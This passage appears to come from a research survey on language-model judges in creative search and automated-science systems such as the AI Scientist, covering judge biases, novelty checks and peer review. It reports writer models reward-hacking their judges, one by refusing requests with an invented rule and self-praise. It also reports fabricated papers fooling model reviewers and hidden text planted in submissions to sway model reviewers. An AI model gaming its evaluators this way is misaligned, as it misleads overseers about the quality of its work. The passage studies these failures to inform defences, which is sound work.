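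Labels had a much larger effect. The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, then told the judge that each was either its own or another language model's. Calling a selection the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on average compared with calling it another model's, and by 0.53 for originality. It made no difference whether the label was true. In a follow-up with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, calling a proposal the judge's own raised its novelty score by 0.24 points and lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

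This test removed the wording that a judge might like, so it doesn't show that self-preference has disappeared from newer models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compared judges' scores with those of other models, found that the style of the answers influenced self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family. Judges that appear to favour their own or related models may often be favouring familiar prose.

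In a search where one model writes every artifact, a preference for that model's work applies to every candidate and should cancel out in comparisons. It would matter if the archive also held human examples, if two models supplied candidates, or if the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, because raising every score makes the filter more lenient. A prompt that describes the archive as the judge's own earlier work might have the same effect. These are inferences from the scoring experiments, as none of the searches described so far varied the authorship labels. Leaving authorship out of the prompt is still an easy precaution.

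### Stories, and whose taste counts

A model judge's preference for familiar prose can affect its ratings of fiction. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human stories and 100 stories by five language models. People and a model judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. People rated the two groups about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the generated ones. The judge gave every generated story a 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities, and gave the human stories lower and more varied scores.

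Perfect scores are a problem even if the stories deserve them, because a search that produces only generated stories couldn't use them to identify the more original ones. The judge did distinguish between human stories, but its ratings agreed little with people's, with rank correlations of 0.31 for how elaborate a story was, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Its creativity ratings were most closely associated with elaboration and not at all with surprise. A search guided by them would probably add detail before it found anything unexpected.

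Judges do not always prefer generated prose. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labelled 150 human plots creative and 150 generated plots uncreative, then tested judges on them. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the human plots an average score of 2.69 and the generated plots 2.02.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless report an accuracy of only 51%, barely better than guessing. They counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, and only 3 of the 300 plots passed. The judge was much better at ranking plots. If its scores were roughly normally distributed, it would rank a random human plot above a random generated one about three-quarters of the time. People who compared pairs from the study's datasets agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so the judge may have ranked the plots about as well as people,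 and the pass mark was too high.

Other results from the study are less encouraging. The judge gave accepted and rejected research papers nearly the same average score, 2.84 and 2.85. When the researchers asked both whether a solution to a practical problem was "conventional" and whether it was "unconventional", about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other.

All of these comparisons depend on whose judgment is the standard. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from a prompt, expert readers preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, experts preferred the generated version in 62% of cases. Lay readers preferred the generated version throughout. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025)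 describes a similar split across earlier studies. A judge that favours generated prose may therefore share the taste of lay readers, and whether that counts as a bias depends on whom the search is meant to please.

### How a small preference would spread

The constant-bonus example in the theory section covered a single round of selection. Over several rounds, a favoured style also spreads by inheritance.

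Suppose a search repeatedly draws two artifacts at random, keeps the one the judge prefers and produces offspring in the same style. A share p of the artifacts is written in a style the judge likes, and such an artifact beats an equally good plain one with probability w. The share in the next generation is

p′ = p + (2w − 1) · p(1 − p).

If the judge picks the styled artifact 55% of the time, the style spreads from 10% of the archive to 90% in about 44 generations. At 51%, it takes about 220 generations. A 55% preference corresponds to a score bonus of only 0.18 standard deviations, and a test on 100 pairs could easily miss it.

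This is an inference from arithmetic, and none of the searches in the earlier sections tracked a style from one generation to the next. Real offspring may lose their parent's style, which would slow the spread, and a language model that already tends to write in that style would speed it up. The harm also depends on what the style replaces. Little is lost if every task description becomes a little longer, but if plain descriptions are more common in some unusual line of tasks, the search may drop that line even though the judge never rejected its ideas. The preference for narrow research questions found earlier would do more harm, because it concerns what an artifact is about.

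### Training a writer against a judge

Training a writing model on a judge's scores optimizes for those scores far more strongly than using the judge as a filter does. Several experiments have trained such models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, while tracking a second measure of quality.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge's reward so that they could observe a writing model learning to exploit it. The reward was the judge's ordinary score plus 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, which was a set of favoured words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. In six of eight runs, the small writing model learned to collect the bonus, and the ordinary score levelled off or fell while the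 total kept rising.

The table shows how models later did on separate tests of the skill they had trained on. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise did worse than one with no training.

| Training | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With a bonus for favoured words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

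A judge's stable preference can produce a growing gap between score and quality. The bonus in Wang and colleagues' work had a fixed size, but only some answers earned it, so the average bonus grew as more answers included the feature. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) states that a fixed bias cannot make a judge's score rise while the true quality falls, which holds if the bias adds the same amount to every output.

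Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training, and it began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at step 116 for favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in failures. The researchers suggest that ordinary training spreads a feature that accompanies good work, and the bonus then takes effect. The pattern is tentative, with only six runs, but it would be a problem for a search because the styles most likely to be exploited would be the ones that at first look like signs of quality.

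In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used judges with no planted bias. They trained small models to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained writer models against these small judges and scored the writers' output with the larger model. With judges that gave a score directly, most writers eventually reached the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

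Judges that reasoned in writing before scoring could still be gamed. The most successful writer learned to refuse the request, justify the refusal with an invented rule and praise itself for refusing, and it did this consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. The larger model's scores had kept rising too, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the outputs. The same writer won about 90% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of several much stronger models.

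A second judge from another company is not necessarily an independent check. The loophole probably carried over to gpt-oss-120b partly because the small judges were trained on its written reasoning. When the researchers left that reasoning out, writers fooled only the judge they trained against. But GPT-4.1 was also fooled, even though it had no part in the training.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict the results of training either. On normal answers, a direct-scoring judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely (alpha 0.88) than a smaller reasoning judge did (alpha 0.86), but training against the two judges led to opposite results.

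The closest of these cases to an open-ended search is in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes a system that improves an agent by rewriting its prompt. The system learned that the judge gave weight to certain keywords, and it rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a meaningless stock passage full of them, which raised the scores. The developers had tuned the judge on 15 examples until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it matched only 51.9%. QDAIF's high-scoring but unpopular texts, and the grey noise in the Picbreeder archives with many personas, may have similar causes, though nobody trained a model to produce them.

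### Which loophole comes first

A judge can have a serious flaw that no writer ever exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with judges that mark answers to mathematics problems and that sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content. They measured how often the writing model produced each kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplied together, these give the flaw's exposure:

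exposure = N · p · a,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers of that kind and a is the share of them that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears once in 1,000 answers earns about 0.2 rewards per step. One that the judge accepts only 30% of the time but that appears in 2% of answers earns about 1.5, so the writer should find it sooner.

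This prediction held up well. In all 12 main runs in which a writer exploited the judge, the flaw with the highest exposure came first, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. Accuracy was again a poor guide. On hard problems, writers exploited a judge that was 97.9% accurate in all three runs, but exploited the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one.

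The researchers had to plant these empty answers in the writer's training data, because the original model produced only 19 in about 175,000 responses. No exploitation occurred in control runs without planting, or on easy problems. On hard problems, most honest answers fail, so an empty answer that the judge accepts is often the only success in its group, and training reinforces it strongly.

Both conditions might arise naturally in an open-ended search. An archive shows the generator its earlier successes, so one worthless artifact that the judge accepts can become a template for others, much as the planted answers did. And if the search moves into an unfamiliar area where the judge rejects most honest attempts, a false acceptance there will have more influence. No search experiment has tested either possibility.

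### Deliberate attacks and defences

People may also set out to fool a judge. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write persuasive papers about experiments that never took place. Three older OpenAI models reviewed the papers and accepted up to 82.0% of them, using a pass mark based on real conference submissions. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. When the researchers explicitly asked them to check for fabrication, they detected it at a rate barely better than chance. Averaging the three reviewers' scores did not prevent the papers from being accepted.

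The papers' author could not see the reviewers' scores or optimise for them. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) added that feedback. A model reviewed 984 real papers and edited them in response, for ten rounds, with instructions to change only the presentation. Afterwards 36% of the papers scored higher and 22% lower. When the same model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% lower, so the edits had a real but small effect. Allowing the model to invent evidence did not help, perhaps because the additions made papers inconsistent or because the model mostly declined to fabricate.

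No human reviewers read the edited papers, so some of the edits may have been improvements. The procedure also continued from each new version whether or not its score had risen. Keeping only the higher-scoring versions would produce larger gains, but some of the increase would be luck, since more than a quarter of the papers scored higher just from being reviewed a second time.

Some submissions to a major machine-learning conference in 2025 contained hidden text meant to influence model reviewers, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). It also reports that a detection company flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely generated. This complicates the tests of novelty verdicts described earlier, which used reviews from that conference as the human standard. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully generated reviews gave higher scores than human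 ones at every level of quality and hardly distinguished between good and bad papers. Sternlicht and colleagues used only papers on which the reviewers agreed, which should reduce the problem, but some of their human verdicts may still have come from models.

Defences have a mixed record. Liu and colleagues rewrote the larger judge's instructions to target the exact trick their writer had learned, and the judge still missed it. Better judges catch some tricks. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-7B accepted two kinds of empty answer on 69% and 86% of problems, while the newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only one kind out of 14. A tiny model built for checking answers accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, and no writer exploited it. But that model compares an answer with a known solution, and a judge of interestingness has no known solution to use.

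Blocking a known loophole may only lead the search to another one. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer, and in all four the generator exploited another. They had correctly predicted the replacement in three of the four runs, so an audit before a run can be useful. But exposure measured at the start predicts only the first loophole, and in some runs a different flaw, which the judge accepted more often, later took over. A designer would therefore have to repeat the audit as the archive changes, using fresh samples from the generator.

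## What happens in automated-science systems

Several systems already use a model's judgments to decide which research gets done. They work on real problems, and some of their papers have gone to outside reviewers who did not know which submissions were machine-written.

### How the AI Scientist judges its own ideas

The best documented of these systems is the AI Scientist (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), built to do machine-learning research without human help. It starts from a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. A language model reads the archive of earlier ideas, proposes a new one with a plan of experiments, and scores it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches a database of papers for up to ten rounds and discards the idea if it finds something too similar. Otherwise, the system runs the experiments, writes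 a paper and passes it to an automated reviewer, which follows the guidelines of a large conference.

The literature check removed few ideas. Lu and colleagues had four models generate ideas on three topics and check their own ideas, and 515 of 616 passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 146 of its 154 ideas. Llama 3.1, whose papers later scored lowest, passed 108. The models also seem to overrate their own ideas. The paper the researchers discuss in most detail began as an idea that the model scored 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty, but the automated reviewer recommended rejecting the finished paper.

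The system is designed to add the reviewer's scores to the archive, where they influence later ideas. But to save time, the researchers generated each batch of about 50 ideas before any paper had a score, so these runs couldn't show how the reviewer's errors would build up over a long search. Even without this feedback, very similar ideas kept appearing across runs and across models.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, tested a later version of the reviewer, which writes five reviews of a paper and then decides whether to accept it, as a conference chair would. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that it accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. It scored 69% on older papers and 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. Human reviewers also scored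 66% in an earlier experiment at another conference.

The automated and human reviewers scored equally but made opposite errors. The automated reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. Human reviewers accepted 48% and 17%, respectively. At these rates, if a search produced 1,000 papers and 50 were good, the automated reviewer would pass about 42 good papers and 494 bad ones, while human reviewers would pass about 24 and 162. The automated reviewer would lose fewer stepping stones, but most of the papers it kept would be bad.

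The researchers also used this reviewer to show that the system's papers improve with newer underlying models. That is plausible, but newer models may also write in a way that the reviewer prefers. Jiang and colleagues showed with invented papers that persuasive writing can sway such reviewers.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) gives model judgments more control over the experiments. The system needs no starting program and tries many variants of an experiment in a branching tree. A model chooses which variants to develop further based on their measured performance, training curves and plots. At the end of each of four stages, a model picks one variant to carry forward, and work on the others stops.

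### Tournaments and measured surprise

Some systems compare ideas in pairs instead of scoring them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found that language models predicted review scores poorly, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell an accepted paper from a rejected one 71.4% of the time. Their system wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 remained after it removed near-duplicates. It then ran a five-round tournament, pairing ideas with similar numbers of wins and awarding one point per win. One of the researchers also chose the best ideas by hand, and only 17 of those 49 choices matched the model's.

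Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses in biomedicine, ranks them with Elo ratings, the method that chess organisations use for players. A model compares two hypotheses, sometimes through a simulated debate, and the winner gains rating points while the loser drops. Beating a higher-rated opponent earns more points. The system then refines and combines the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament. For hypotheses with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

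1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If one hypothesis is rated 200 points above another, there is a 76% chance that the same judge will prefer it. Rising ratings alone therefore don't show that the hypotheses are getting better. Laboratory tests would be stronger evidence, but Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) note in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* that work on such systems had tested only one or two ideas this way, which is too few to evaluate a ranking.

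AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, searches datasets for surprising findings. It repeatedly asks a model whether a hypothesis is true and uses the answers to estimate the model's belief as a probability distribution. It then analyses the data, shows the model the result and asks again. It measures surprise by how far the belief after the result is from the belief before it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The search favours lines of inquiry that have produced large changes in belief.

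Here the model doesn't have to judge what is interesting, and the data can prove its expectations wrong. But specialists may already know a finding that surprises the model, and even a finding that is new and correct may lead to no further discoveries. A mistake in the analysis or a chance correlation in a small dataset could also change the model's belief, and the search would then reward the error, much as curiosity formulas reward static on a screen.

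### One paper through peer review

In 2025, the AI Scientist's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as agreed. The other two scored too low. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted. The main conference accepted 32%, and the developers judged that none of their three papers would have met its standard.

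People also did much of the choosing. Yamada and colleagues had the system propose about 40 ideas and picked three. They ran each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. They wanted to find out whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would. The result is therefore evidence that the system can carry out and write up an idea, but it is little evidence about whether the system can tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

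The paper that passed review also had a flaw that could make its results unreliable. It tested a training method meant to help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the method didn't help. The reviewers liked this clear negative result, which suited the workshop's theme. When the developers examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data. According to the developers' summary, the reviewers objected to other things, such as the narrow range of experiments.

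### Tracing generated research to its sources

An idea can also look new only because a reviewer doesn't know its source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume that research documents written by language models were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 10 papers by the AI Scientist, 4 proposals that Si, Yang and Hashimoto published as examples, and 36 new proposals from a slightly smaller run of their system.

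The experts concluded that 18 of the 50 documents either matched an earlier method step by step or borrowed a large part of it without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of all the documents. The other six were not verified because the researchers could not reach the authors. The confirmed cases included 3 of the 10 AI Scientist papers and 2 of the 4 published examples.

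One of those examples proposed a way to measure a language model's uncertainty. It followed a published method closely but changed the terms, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers in the original study had not noticed the similarity. New terminology can evidently hide an old idea from experts who are not looking for a source.

The experts' instructions may have made them too quick to see copying, although the authors' confirmations reduce that risk. The study also included no human proposals for comparison. The experts would presumably have found copying in some of those too, so the 24% doesn't show how much more often models copy than people do.

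The system's literature check should have caught the copies, but it removed only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi used GPT-4o to disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were given a proposal alongside its source, each identified about 89% of the copies. When they had to search for the source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 51.3% and GPT-4o 68.5%, which suggests that the main difficulty was finding the right paper.

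### Novelty checks that reject too much

A novelty check that finds the right papers can still reject ideas that are new. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for both this error and the opposite one, accepting ideas that aren't new. They had a model disguise each of 95 recent papers in four ways, producing 380 proposals that a check should reject. They gave each check a short list of related papers that included the source, then removed the source and ran the check again. The second time, the check should have accepted the proposal.

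The researchers also needed new ideas that had proved valuable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 3,000 ideas that built on 30 published papers, and another model compared them with the literature from before and after March 2026. An idea qualified if later papers had established at least one of its contributions and earlier papers had established none. The researchers used 400 of the qualifying ideas.

The table shows five of the checks, all with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The last column covers 100 new ideas to which the researchers added one contribution from an earlier paper. A good check should still pass them, since most research builds on earlier work.

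| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the source (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected (of 400) | Ideas with one borrowed part passed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 18 |
| AI Scientist-v2, with an added verdict | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 29 |
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto's system | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
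| ClaimNov, the researchers' own | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |

The AI Scientist's 2024 check rejected all 380 disguised papers, but it rejected 91 of them even without the source. The source therefore changed the result in 289 cases, or 76%. Liu and Zhai found a similar rate when they gave the same check an exact copy.

The 51.8% matters more for an open-ended search because it is the best available estimate of how often such a check discards an idea that researchers later find worth publishing. The estimate is still rough, because models wrote the ideas and decided which ones qualified, and an idea needed only one contribution in common with later work. Publication is also weak evidence that the work became a stepping stone, since it shows only that someone thought the work worth doing.

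The check in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's system rejected 96% of the later-published ideas in this audit but removed only about 1% of proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's run. This is probably because the audit used a newer model and gave the check a list of closely related papers, which it has to find itself in normal use. If so, a better search tool could turn a filter that misses copies into one that rejects nearly everything, and a designer who counted only the copies it caught would see this as an improvement.

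A novelty check can catch copies without rejecting many good ideas, as the last two rows show. ClaimNov splits a proposal into its separate contributions, looks for earlier work on each one, and then judges the proposal as a whole. It rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas, but 11.8% when Liu and colleagues gave the final judge only the most similar abstracts. Simpler methods can also beat the deployed checks. For example, Sternlicht and colleagues found that a plain prompt outperformed the AI Scientist's check.

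### When researchers carried out the ideas

None of these tests shows whether an idea works. The two studies by Si and colleagues come closer because they followed ideas from proposal to result. In the first, 79 experts reviewed ideas about prompting language models without knowing who had written them, and rated the system's ideas as significantly more novel than those of human experts.

For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, 24 from the system and 19 from people. They spent an average of about 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

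| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | System's ideas, before | System's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. Their final averages were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the system's early advantage disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

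Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high costs, and methods that barely improved on simple alternatives. Some of the system's proposals had also impressed reviewers by promising studies with human raters. In six projects, the researchers replaced those studies with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Excluding these six projects did not change the conclusions.

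The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change what others have published. Perhaps the second group of reviewers found more earlier work, or perhaps disappointing results made the whole idea seem less original. The second explanation fits conference reviews, where novelty scores correlate closely with the decision to accept or reject.

Human judges have this problem as much as models do. Si and colleagues found that experts' scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated. Among the system's ideas, those rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A model that agreed perfectly with experts about untested ideas would therefore still be a poor guide to which ones to pursue, and training it on the experts' scores could teach it their mistakes.

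Selection may have made the system's ideas look better than they were. They came from the top of a ranking of about 200 ideas per topic, whereas each human expert had submitted just one. If the ranking favoured ideas that read well, and human reviewers have a similar bias, the first scores would have been too high, as the top score in a large sample usually is. Researchers could test this by carrying out a random sample of all the system's ideas. The result might also differ for models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the ideas, and for research that takes longer than three months.

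### When a computer can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, a system can often find out whether a result is correct without a judge. A computer can run a program and measure its performance, or check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Si and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose language models propose new ideas based on how earlier ones performed when run. It has found more efficient ways to multiply matrices and new constructions for open mathematical problems.

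New algorithms of this kind show that AI can reach results beyond its training data. But no model had to judge what was interesting. People had decided long before that faster matrix multiplication was worth looking for, and running the programs showed whether they worked.

A system with a fixed goal can use measured performance to choose which intermediate results to build on. An open-ended search has no fixed goal to show which steps were useful. Checking for correctness doesn't solve this problem, because a proof checker also accepts theorems that are true but pointless.

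### The ideas that nobody tried

Testing a model's judgment of what is worth pursuing would require a system to choose its own questions and outsiders to assess those choices, without people first removing the weaker ones. Of the systems described here, The AI Scientist came closest in its workshop experiment, but its developers chose 3 of about 40 ideas.

Even an unfiltered test of a system's output would show only its false positives. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that ran five experiments on each of 50 ideas and flagged 19 ideas for people to inspect because at least one run had given interesting results. Three outside reviewers rated the papers on these 19, and an internal reviewer who examined them in detail could veto any that did not hold up. This procedure can show how many of the flagged discoveries are false, but not how many real discoveries were among the other 31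 ideas.

Even less is recorded when a system rejects an idea before running any experiment. Liu and colleagues' audit partly fills this gap, but it used ideas written for the audit rather than ideas that a working system had rejected. It also treats each verdict separately. In some systems, the generator tries again after a rejection, and over many attempts it might produce either more original ideas or copies that are harder to recognise. Liu and colleagues ran only a small pilot of this loop and left its effect on the final ideas to future work.

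Running the ideas that a judge rejects would give a first estimate of how many good ones it wrongly rejects, and need not be expensive. The literature check in the 2024 AI Scientist experiments discarded 101 ideas. At the reported cost of up to $15 per paper, the system could have tried all of them for about $1,500. Four human reviews of each paper, at the $50 per review that Si and colleagues paid, would have added about $20,000. Reviewers could have compared these papers with papers on accepted ideas, without knowing which were which. The comparison would have to allow for technical failures, since the system completed papers for only 290 of the 515 ideas that passed the check.
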